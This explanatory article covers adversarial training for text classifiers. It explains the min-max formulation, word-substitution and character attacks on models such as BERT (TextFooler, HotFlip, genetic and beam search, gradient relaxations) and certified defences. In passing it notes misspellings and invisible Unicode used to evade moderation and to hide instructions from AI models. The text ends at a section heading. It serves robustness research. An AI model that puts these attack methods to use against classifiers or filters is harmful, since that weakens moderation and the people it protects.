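# Adversarial training for text models on discrete inputs

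## What is adversarial training, and what changes when the input is text?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more resistant to inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. Ordinary training fits a model to the original examples. In adversarial training, the developer first searches for the alteration to each example that most increases the model's error, then fits the model to the altered version. Researchers developed the modern form of the method on image classifiers. It is harder to apply to text because text consists of separate symbols, and the usual way of finding harmful inputs relies on values that can change by small amounts.

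*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a short film review, "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier based on Google's language model BERT labels it positive with 99% confidence. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" makes the classifier label the review negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%. "Spotless performance" is slightly odd, but hardly anyone would read it as negative.

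A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each label, here positive and negative. It computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, word pieces or characters, depending on the model's fixed vocabulary. Each token can be represented as a one-hot vector, a row with one place for every vocabulary entry and zeros everywhere except for a 1 in that token's place. Multiplying this row by a large table called the embedding matrix selects one row of the table. The selected row is the token's embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and all later computation starts from the embeddings. Swapping "Perfect" for "Spotless" at the start of the review changes which row of the table is selected there.

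The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct label. For the original review, the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. After the one-word swap, "positive" gets a probability of at most 0.005, so the loss is at least −ln 0.005, or about 5.3, which is several hundred times higher. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes when each number it depends on changes slightly. Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters (its adjustable weights, usually including the embedding matrix) and moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

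### Training on the worst case

An attacker who has the model can compute a gradient too, but with respect to the input, and go uphill. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula. In a form that also covers text, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{S}(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

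Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $L$ is the loss. The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}(x)$ contains every altered input that an attacker may use in place of $x$. The inner maximization attacks the model by holding $\theta$ fixed and searching this set for the input with the highest loss. The outer minimization then adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average of these highest losses. In practice, the two steps alternate. The training program finds high-loss versions of a batch of examples, takes an ordinary training step on them, and repeats with the updated model.

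The formula is useful because it covers every input in the perturbation set, not just a list of known attacks. If the inner maximum for a review is low enough, no allowed change to that review can fool the model. This holds only for the true maximum. A weak search returns a loss that is too low, so a model trained against it can look robust when it isn't.

For images, projected gradient descent (PGD) gets close to the inner maximum. The perturbation set is usually a small box around the image, in which every pixel value may move by at most some amount $\epsilon$ that a viewer would not notice. PGD starts at a random point in the box and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It moves every pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If that step has left the box, it goes back to the nearest point inside, and then it repeats the whole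 procedure:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the return to the box. (The method climbs; the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.) Nothing guarantees that it finds the highest point, since the loss has many separate peaks. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the peaks it reached lay far apart and still had nearly the same height. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-based attack was likely to do much better, while allowing that some isolated higher peak might exist.

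### What fails for text

PGD changes an input in small steps, but text is made of discrete words, so no small step leads from "perfect" to "spotless". The one-hot vectors of any two different words are the same distance apart, which puts "spotless" no nearer to "perfect" than "dreadful" is. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, observe that such vectors do not admit "infinitesimal perturbation". Embeddings do have near and far neighbors, and a gradient step on them is easy to compute, but the resulting point almost never matches a row of the embedding matrix, so it corresponds to no text. Miyato and colleagues perturbed the embeddings to reduce overfitting and explicitly not as a defense, since an attacker can presumably submit only text. Moving from the perturbed point to the nearest real token often takes a large jump,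 and the gradient describes only what happens close to the starting point. An attacker therefore has to choose among a huge number of separate alternatives, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a hard combinatorial problem. Attack programs use various shortcuts to search them.

The formula also changes the input while keeping the label $y$ fixed, which is safe for an image if nobody can see the change. But *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different pieces of text are never indistinguishable, so text needs a standard other than "too small to notice". Usually the standard is that the meaning must stay the same, and changing a single word can violate it. TextFooler, the program behind the "Spotless" review, swaps words for presumed synonyms. In one review it turned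 a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake given the new wording.

When Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of a text, the average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the researchers' threshold of 4. They then tightened the program's similarity requirements to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the apparent fragility therefore came from edits that a careful reader would have rejected. Such edits are also bad training data, because they teach the model to answer "positive" for a text that is no longer positive. Training on TextFooler's original output lowered the model's accuracy, but training on the stricter version's output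 did not.

Even a faithful synonym can change the correct label. If the task is to distinguish Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label. So no single perturbation set suits every text task, and whoever trains the model has to decide which edits to allow.

Editing text can change the length of the input, whereas PGD adds a perturbation with the same height and width as the image. Dropping one letter from "performance" gives a model that reads characters a shorter sequence, in which everything after the gap has moved one place to the left. With word pieces, even a typo that keeps the number of letters the same can change the number of tokens, because the tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar string into several known pieces. Edit distance can compare strings of different lengths. It is the smallest number of character insertions,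 deletions and replacements that turn one string into another, so "Perfect" and "Perfct" are at distance 1. Changes in length have also limited attempts to prove a classifier safe. According to *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025), the most common technique tracks the range of values that each number in the network can take and assumes an input of fixed length, so these proofs have covered replacements of characters or words but not insertions or deletions.

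### Who alters text, and how

Attackers edit characters, swap words, add tokens or reword whole sentences. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) sort the research literature in much the same way in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (natural language processing), with another group for combinations of these methods.

Character edits are common outside the laboratory. For *NoisyHate*, Ye and Le (2023) collected toxic words that social platform users had deliberately misspelled to get past moderation, and found that the misspellings still worked against BERT, the related RoBERTa and Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer. Goyal and colleagues cite an even simpler trick, in which adding full stops and spaces lowered Perspective API's toxicity scores. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) reports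 that attackers now use invisible Unicode characters to disguise words from email filters. These characters first became popular as a way to hide instructions from AI models.

Programs that generate misspellings imitate these people only roughly. *Perturbations in the Wild*, a 2022 study, searched real comments for offensive words as altered by TextBugger, a well-known program of this kind. On Reddit, 51.6% of the altered spellings were each used by at least 50 commenters. In a collection of 34 million comments on news sites, only 7.1% appeared at all. Training a model on such output therefore includes training it on some spellings that hardly anyone writes.

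Synonym swaps like "Spotless" come mostly from researchers' programs. They are among the most studied attacks, perhaps because a list of permitted synonyms gives a well-defined perturbation set. People who want to evade moderation change text in more varied ways. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes how online writers alter their language to get past automated moderation while keeping it understandable to other people. Their methods include respelling, abbreviations, emoji, code words and paraphrase. Paraphrase is the least constrained of these, and its perturbation set is the hardest to write down because it includes every sentence with the same meaning.

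Spammers add tokens through "text salting", which means padding a malicious email with harmless text that the filter reads but the recipient never sees. According to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), researchers at the security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails that used it. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes senders who hide the padding with CSS, the code that controls how text looks on a page.

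*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) argues that attacks on classifiers (such as spam filters and sentiment classifiers), search systems, chatbots and the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training often share a structure, although researchers have tended to study each separately.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack has tried to change them. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. An attack normally skips inputs that the model already misclassifies.

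TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* works through a case with 200 film-review snippets and an attack that misspells words. The model classified 157 of the snippets correctly, for a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack tried those 157 and succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. The other 29 survived, and 29 out of 200 is an accuracy under attack of 14.5%. The three numbers are tied together:

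$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

The success rate is a share of 157, while both accuracies are shares of 200. Accuracy under attack means little without the clean accuracy, because a useless classifier can score well on it. If a test set has equally many positive and negative reviews, a classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% under any attack, well above 14.5%.

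Accuracy under attack also depends on which attack is used. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, ran different word-replacement attacks on the same classifiers. In their most extreme case, a model with 76.8% clean accuracy fell to 27.6% under an older attack called BAE and to 5.8% under their own. Their attack changed almost twice as many words and stayed slightly less close to the original meaning, so the two attacks did not search quite the same perturbation set. Still, word replacement could clearly reduce that model's accuracy well below 27.6%. A failed attack shows only that its search found no adversarial example. Certified accuracy, where it can be computed, gives a stronger guarantee because it counts only inputs for which a proof shows that no member of the perturbation set causes an error.

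Much of the research on text classifiers uses two datasets, AG News and IMDB. AG News consists of news items, each with a title and a short description, to be classified by topic as world, sports, business, or science and technology. *Text Understanding from Scratch*, the 2015 paper that describes how the dataset was built, gives 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items, split evenly among the topics. IMDB, which is distributed on Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all strongly positive or strongly negative. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) report an average length of 44 words for AG News and 208 for IMDB. Because of this difference, they let attackers change up to 30% of the words in a news item but only 10% in a film review, which is about 13 and 21 words for texts of average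 length.

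## Why is the worst-case text so hard to find?

Suppose a text has $n$ words and each word has $k$ permitted substitutes. Every position then has $k+1$ options, counting the original word, so the perturbation set contains $(k+1)^n$ texts. If exactly $m$ words change, there are $\binom{n}{m}$ ways to pick the positions and $k^m$ ways to fill them.

Take an AG News item of average length, with 44 words, of which an attacker may change 13. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark supplies these limits, also allow at most 50 substitutes per word. Changing exactly 13 words gives

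$$\binom{44}{13}\times 50^{13}\approx (5.2\times 10^{10})\times(1.2\times 10^{22})\approx 6\times 10^{32}$$

texts, and allowing fewer changes as well adds less than 1% to that. A computer that checked a million texts per second would need about $2\times 10^{19}$ years. The benchmark gives an attack 50 × 44 = 2,200 queries, where a query means running the model once on a candidate text. That is just enough to try each substitute for each word once.

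The search is hard because words interact. If each word affected the loss independently, 2,200 queries would be plenty, despite the number of possible combinations. An attacker could test each substitute alone, find the best one for each word, and apply the 13 that raise the loss most. But suppose either "thrilling" or "moving" is enough for a classifier to label a review positive. Replacing one of them with a synonym that the classifier doesn't treat as positive hardly changes its confidence. Replacing both changes the label, but the attacker can't predict this from the results of the single swaps.

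Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that finding the worst-case text is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast in every case would also yield fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Each word stands for one number and its only substitute stands for zero, and the score is highest when the text's numbers add up to the total. Finding the highest-scoring text therefore solves subset sum.

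### Greedy search, beams and populations

Attack programs therefore use heuristics, which search a small part of the set and usually find a harmful text there. The heuristics that need the least computation rank the words by importance and then replace them one at a time.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops. It ranks the words by that drop, skipping function words such as "the". For the top word, it collects up to 50 of the nearest words in an embedding table built for finding synonyms, then discards any that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining candidate changes the model's prediction, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most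 and moves to the next word. Against BERT on AG News, this took 357 queries per text on average and cut accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%.

A word can matter a great deal and still have no harmful synonym. PWWS, the method of Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes this into account by trying all the substitutes before it ranks the words. Its score for word $i$ is

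$$H_i=\mathrm{softmax}(S)_i\cdot \Delta P_i$$

where $S_i$ is the drop in the correct label's probability when an "unknown" token replaces the word, and $\Delta P_i$ is the drop that its best substitute causes. The softmax function turns the list of $S$ values into positive weights that sum to 1. PWWS then applies the chosen substitutes in order of $H$ until the label changes. It picks every substitute on the original text, though, so it never asks whether a different synonym would work better once other words have changed.

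*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them and uses a second copy of BERT to propose substitutes. BERT was originally trained to fill in missing words, so its proposals tend to fit the context. They also include antonyms, which the program has to filter out for sentiment tasks. The attack needed 213 queries per text on AG News and cut accuracy to 10.6%, but it used a different substitution set from TextFooler's.

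All three methods are greedy, because they never undo a swap. They also depend on an importance score measured one word at a time, so in the example above both "thrilling" and "moving" would look unimportant.

Beam search explores more combinations of swaps than greedy search. At each step, it tries every possible single swap on each text it has kept, then keeps the best $b$ results instead of only one. It can therefore find swaps that have little effect alone but work well together. However, the number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, while for ranked greedy search it grows in proportion to length. Beam search also still misses any combination whose early steps all fall outside the top $b$.

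Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses 60, each starting with one swap. For every new generation, the program picks pairs of parents, favoring texts close to fooling the model, and builds a child by taking each word from either parent at random. It then makes one more swap in the child, using a language model to discard words that don't fit. The best text carries over unchanged, and the search ends after at most 20 generations. On IMDB reviews it succeeded 97% of the time, against 52% for repeated single swaps. However, that baseline picked the words to replace at random, so the gap is weak evidence of how genetic search compares with a good greedy search.

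Searches must use the same perturbation set to be compared fairly, and in many papers they had not. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) used the same set for each search. The table shows its results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and no limit on queries. Particle swarm search resembles genetic search, but each candidate also copies words from the best texts found so far.

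| Search method | Attack success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, ranked as in PWWS | 58.2% | 395 |
| Greedy, all words tried at each step | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Beam, $b=8$ | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Ranking words by deletion was barely better than random order here, although with a different source of synonyms its success rate was 91.9%, against 72.3% for random order. Success generally rose with the number of queries. Genetic search was an exception, with a higher success rate than beam search in only one of 15 comparisons despite using more queries in 11. The search that used the most queries found harmful versions of many reviews for which the low-query searches had found none, and nobody knows how many it missed.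 Adversarial training constantly needs new examples, so it usually has to use the low-query methods at the top of the table.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Someone who has the model's parameters can avoid most of these queries. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of a swap without running the model on the altered text. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ takes 1 away from one entry of the one-hot vector and adds 1 to another. Multiplying both changes by the slope of the loss gives

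$$L(x_{i:\,a\to b})-L(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}\;=\;(e_b-e_a)^{\top} g_i$$

where $x_i^{(a)}$ is the entry for token $a$ at position $i$, $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass supply all the slopes. For a 44-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, that is enough to score 1.3 million possible swaps.

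The formula assumes the loss changes linearly from $e_a$ to $e_b$. For a smooth loss, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the embeddings. Lei and colleagues point out that even synonyms can have distant embeddings, and that common network components such as ReLU (which outputs zero for any negative input) make the slope of the loss change abruptly. *GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes the errors of gradient-guided token searches to the same cause.

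*ADAPT* (2026) showed how poor HotFlip's estimate can be by testing it on a language model while searching for text that strongly activates chosen internal features. The test used GCG, a later search method that uses this estimate to shortlist tokens and then runs the model on a sample of them. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, higher-ranked tokens were hardly more likely than lower-ranked ones to bring a real improvement. The estimate also favored certain common tokens and undervalued others that did help.

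The estimate is even less reliable for several swaps at once, because it just adds up the separate estimates and ignores how words such as "thrilling" and "moving" reinforce each other. HotFlip's attack deals with this by making one swap, recomputing the gradient on the new text, and then choosing the next, with a beam of 10 candidates. That is too slow for training, so Ebrahimi and colleagues apply all the top-scoring swaps from a single gradient together. They acknowledge that this makes the attack used in training weaker than the one they test with.

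A compromise is to use the gradient only to choose which words to try replacing. Lei and colleagues pick five words by the size of the gradient, then run the classifier on combinations of substitutes for them. They tested this on three tasks against a convolutional network (a classifier that scans the text through short windows), changing at most 20% of the words. The combined method succeeded on 45% to 56% of texts, compared with 25% to 45% for greedy search with real queries and 3% to 13% for choosing swaps by the gradient estimate alone. Part of its lead probably comes from the setup, because the classifier's output contained some random noise, which can hide the small gain from a single swap.

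### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search works better than the size of the space would lead one to expect, and Lei and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in $S$. The function $f$ is monotone if adding positions never lowers it. That always holds here, because the attacker can leave the extra words alone. It is submodular if returns diminish, meaning that for any sets $X\subseteq Y$ and any position $i$ outside $Y$,

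$$f(X\cup\{i\})-f(X)\;\ge\; f(Y\cup\{i\})-f(Y).$$

In words, a new position is worth at least as much early in the attack as late.

When both conditions hold and the score is never negative, adding the best remaining position at each of $m$ steps reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score possible with $m$ changes. At each step, adding all $m$ positions of the best solution would close the gap to the optimum. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so the best single position closes at least $1/m$ of it. After $m$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/m)^m$ of the original gap, and this fraction is less than $1/e$.

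Even where the guarantee applies, it may not settle whether an attack exists. If some text gives the wrong label a probability of 0.7, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 0.44, which leaves the prediction correct in a two-label task. The guarantee also assumes that $f(S)$ is known, although computing it may require trying every combination of substitutes at the positions in $S$. A practical greedy attack instead keeps its earlier substitutes fixed and varies only the new one.

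Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified classifiers. The first is a convolutional network with no final softmax layer, no overlapping windows, and no negative output weights, and the proof covers only swaps that never lower a filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, with a single hidden unit, positive weights, and an activation function that rises ever more slowly. ReLU does not meet that last condition. The conditions on the convolutional network exclude the "thrilling" and "moving" case, in which the attack has to remove evidence for the correct label instead of adding evidence for the wrong one. In that case, the second swap has far more effect after the first than it would alone, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

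BERT is a transformer, so every token can change how the model processes every other token, and it has both positive and negative weights. The proofs don't rule out swaps that reinforce each other in such a model. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may still be approximately submodular. In their BERT experiments, greedy search that tried all words at each step came within 0.3 to 6.4 percentage points of the eight-text beam search. This is weak evidence, because beam search is also a heuristic, and particle swarm search beat greedy search by almost 12 points on the Yelp reviews in the table.

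### Checking meaning and grammar

So far the substitution sets have been taken as given, but a program has to decide which texts belong in the perturbation set, and it cannot ask a person 2,200 times per text. Instead, it uses an embedding table to judge whether two words are synonyms, a tagger to identify parts of speech, and a sentence encoder to turn sentences into vectors it can compare. Each of these models makes its own mistakes, and a search for extreme cases is good at finding them. Checks on whole sentences also make the word choices depend on each other, because a swap that passes alone may fail after another one.

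Morris and colleagues found that attacks often let through edits that damage grammar or meaning. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of those from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. Many were mistakes that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "a grating, emaciated flick". When people rated how well the edits preserved meaning, the genetic attack averaged 2.70 out of 5, even lower than TextFooler.

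Stricter rules cut TextFooler's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. They combined the grammar checker with a minimum similarity of 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The similarity limits caused nearly all of the drop. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than 2 points on every dataset, while removing the word-similarity limit raised it to between 53% and 87%.

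Better search did not make up for the loss. Under the strict limits, genetic search used about 160 times as many queries as greedy search, but succeeded on 12.0% of short film-review snippets, compared with 10.6% for greedy search. When Ebrahimi and colleagues had earlier required close synonyms with the same part of speech, HotFlip could fool a sentiment classifier with one or two swaps on only 2% of the sentences the classifier had labeled correctly.

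Adversarial training may not need such a strict standard, though. It needs the label to stay correct, and an edit can distort the meaning without making the label wrong. When Alzantot and colleagues showed 20 volunteers reviews altered by their attack, 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment.

### What a weak search does to training

Training lowers the loss on the texts that the search returns but does not directly correct the texts it never reaches. The model can therefore improve on its training objective just by becoming harder to search. If single swaps no longer have visible effects, a greedy attack has nothing to guide it, even though some pairs of swaps may still be harmful. The model then resists the search procedure, which is much weaker than resisting the whole perturbation set.

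Measuring the difference requires a perturbation set small enough to check completely. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) kept the set small by allowing only a few changes per text. If each character can be replaced only by one of its neighbors on the keyboard, the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 versions with up to three typos. Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional classifiers on examples found by HotFlip, attacked them with HotFlip again, and then tested them on every permitted text.

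On movie-review sentences with typos, the trained model kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip but only 25.8% under the exhaustive check. HotFlip therefore missed a version that fooled the model for about half of all test sentences. The gap was much smaller for synonym swaps on the same sentences (76.8% against 74.6%) and for typos in AG News items (85.5% against 81.6%), so a weak search does not always miss many harmful versions. But the three HotFlip scores lie within 11 points of each other, and you can't tell from them alone which model has a large gap.

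Nobody can check every combination of substitutions in a text of ordinary length when each word has 50 substitutes. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) therefore treats accuracy under genetic search as an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

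## How can a search over tokens be turned into a continuous problem?

Relaxation replaces the separate words with a continuous region of embedding space, whereas most of the attacks described so far run the model on real texts, one candidate at a time. Inside this region, an attack can raise the loss in small steps, as PGD does with images, and then map the result back to real words if the output must be text. Four kinds of region are common: mixtures of the whole vocabulary, the convex hull of a word's substitutes, a box around those substitutes, and a ball around the original embedding.

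### Mixtures of the whole vocabulary

A model normally looks up one embedding per position. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, feed it a weighted average of all the embeddings in the table instead:

$$e(\pi_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{V}\pi_{ij}\,e_j,\qquad \pi_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j}\pi_{ij}=1$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, and $\pi_{ij}$ is that token's weight at position $i$. If one weight is 1, the result is the embedding of an ordinary token. With a weight of 0.9 on "perfect" and 0.1 on "spotless", the model's input is a point a tenth of the way from the embedding of "perfect" to that of "spotless". No text produces that point, but it lets the program move from one word to the other gradually.

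The weights are also probabilities. Drawing one token per position from them gives a real text, and the average loss over such texts cannot exceed the highest loss among them. Computing that average exactly requires running the model on every possible text. Computing the loss at the averaged embedding takes only one run, but the result can be higher than the loss of any real text.

Gumbel-softmax sampling is a compromise. The program keeps a score $\Theta_{ij}$ for every token at every position, adds random noise $g_{ij}$, and turns the results into weights:

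$$\tilde\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

A high temperature $T$ spreads the weight almost evenly. As $T$ approaches 0, nearly all the weight goes to one token. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each token wins with the probability given by the softmax of the scores. At low $T$, the mixture is therefore close to a randomly drawn real text, but the program can still compute a gradient for the scores. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, use a "straight-through" version. The model receives only the winning token, but the program computes the gradient as if the model had received the mixture.

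Guo and colleagues optimized the scores for 100 steps, then sampled up to 100 discrete texts per news item until the classifier mislabeled one. This cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%. TextFooler cut it to 12.5%, but the two attacks search different perturbation sets. Guo and colleagues' search can use any token, and only penalties for changed meaning and unlikely wording constrain it. In one news item about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union, it changed "Turkey" to "Barcelona" and "European Commission" to "eurozone Union". The classifier's label changed from world to business, but the item no longer described the same event.

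*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the noise and applies PGD to the weights directly. After each gradient step, the program replaces the weights with the nearest valid set, which makes many of them exactly zero. A second correction limits how widely the weights spread, measured by $1-\sum_j \pi_{ij}^2$, which is 0 when one token has all the weight. In one run, these corrections narrowed about 65,000 candidate tokens per position to about 10. At every step, the program also picks the token with the largest weight at each position and tests the resulting text. A better mixture does not always give a better text, and sometimes many steps pass before the text improves.

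### Regions around one word

A mixture of the whole vocabulary can drift toward any word, including "dreadful". If there is a list of permitted substitutes, the program can set every other token's weight to zero. The embeddings it can still reach for a word with substitution set $S$, which includes the word itself, form the convex hull of the set:

$$\mathrm{hull}(S)=\Big\{\sum_{s\in S} w_s e_s \;:\; w_s\ge 0,\ \sum_{s\in S} w_s=1\Big\}$$

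In two dimensions, the convex hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, choose it because it is the smallest convex region that contains every substitute. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The hull also takes less computation to search, since a 44-word text with 50 substitutes per word needs 2,244 weights, compared with 1.3 million when searching a whole vocabulary of 30,000.

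Dong and colleagues compute the weights as a softmax of unrestricted numbers, so no gradient step can leave the hull. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) draw the starting weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose settings determine whether the samples lie close to single words or to the average of all of them. Both groups use the hull for training, Dong's in a method called ASCC and Zhou's in one called DNE.

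*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* uses a box instead. For each coordinate $k$ of the embedding, it records the lowest and highest values among the substitutes:

$$\min_{s\in S} e_{s,k}\;\le\; z_k\;\le\;\max_{s\in S} e_{s,k}$$

The box contains the hull, but also points that take one coordinate from one word and another coordinate from a different word. The box is useful because a program can easily carry its lower and upper limits through the layers of a network, which is how interval bound propagation proves a model robust.

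A norm ball ignores the substitutes altogether. It contains every point within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original embedding $e_w$:

$$\{\,e_w+r \;:\; \|r\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Miyato and colleagues set one such limit for all the embeddings in a text together. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) limits each token separately, to a ball with a radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. FreeLB and SMART, two training methods for language models, also limit the size of perturbations.

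### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. The original word lies at (0, 0) and its two substitutes at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hull is the triangle with these points as corners, and the box is the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The table shows the highest value that each of two made-up loss functions reaches in each region.

| Region | Loss $x+y$ | Loss $4xy$ |
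|---|---|---|
| The three real words | 1 | 0 |
| Convex hull | 1 | 1 |
| Ball of radius 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Box | 2 | 4 |
| Ball of radius 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The maximum of $x+y$ over the hull is 1, the same as over the real words. The two maxima match for any linear loss, because a linear loss reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner, and every corner is a word. They also match for any convex loss, including the usual loss of a classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the embeddings. The unit ball extends past the line between the substitutes, and $x+y$ reaches 1.41 there at about (0.71, 0.71). In the box it reaches 2 at (1, 1), where there is no word. This gap can grow with the number of dimensions. With eight substitutes, each one unit along its own axis, and the sum of the coordinates as the loss, the maximum is still 1 over the real words but 8 over the box.

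The loss $4xy$ rises only when both coordinates are positive, and no real word has two positive coordinates. But the loss is 1 at the hull's midpoint, (½, ½). This point is an equal mix of the two substitutes, while a text can contain only one word at that position. Because neural networks are not linear, a search inside a hull can find harmful points like this even when every real substitute is harmless.

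The looseness of the box depends on the direction of the axes. If you turn the axes by 45 degrees, one side of the box lies along the line between the two substitutes, and the maximum over the box falls to 1 for both losses, the same as over the hull. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* therefore trains a layer that transforms the word vectors before the program draws the box. Training encourages the layer to arrange each word's substitutes so that a box fits them closely.

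If a region contains every permitted substitute, the maximum loss over the region is at least as high as the maximum over the real words. So if the loss is low enough everywhere in the hull or the box, no substitution can fool the model. A high maximum doesn't show that a substitution can fool the model, because it may lie at a point that matches no word. The ball of radius 0.5 contains no word except the original, so its maximum is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the maximum over the real words. It is too low for the first loss (0.71, when a real substitute gives 1) and too high for the second (0.5, when every real word gives 0).

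Even for the hull, the bound requires the region's true maximum or a number provably above it, and a gradient search may stop at a lower value. The gradient of $4xy$ is zero at the original word, so a search that started there would stay there, at a loss of 0. Starting from a random point, as PGD does, avoids this problem, but the search can still stop at a local maximum below the true one.

Regions for single words also ignore any limit on how many words may change, since every word can move at once. Huang and colleagues build the limit in by drawing one hull around whole texts. They take each text $p^{(m)}$ that differs from the original $x_0$ by a single swap and push it $\delta$ times as far away, where $\delta$ is the number of permitted changes:

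$$z^{(m)}=x_0+\delta\,\big(p^{(m)}-x_0\big)$$

A text with $\delta$ swaps at different positions is the average of $\delta$ of these stretched points, so it lies inside their hull. For the 44-word news item with 13 permitted changes, the hull of the original and 2,200 stretched points contains all of the roughly $6\times10^{32}$ texts. The drawback is that each stretched point moves a single word 13 times as far as a real substitute would.

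### How small the balls are in practice

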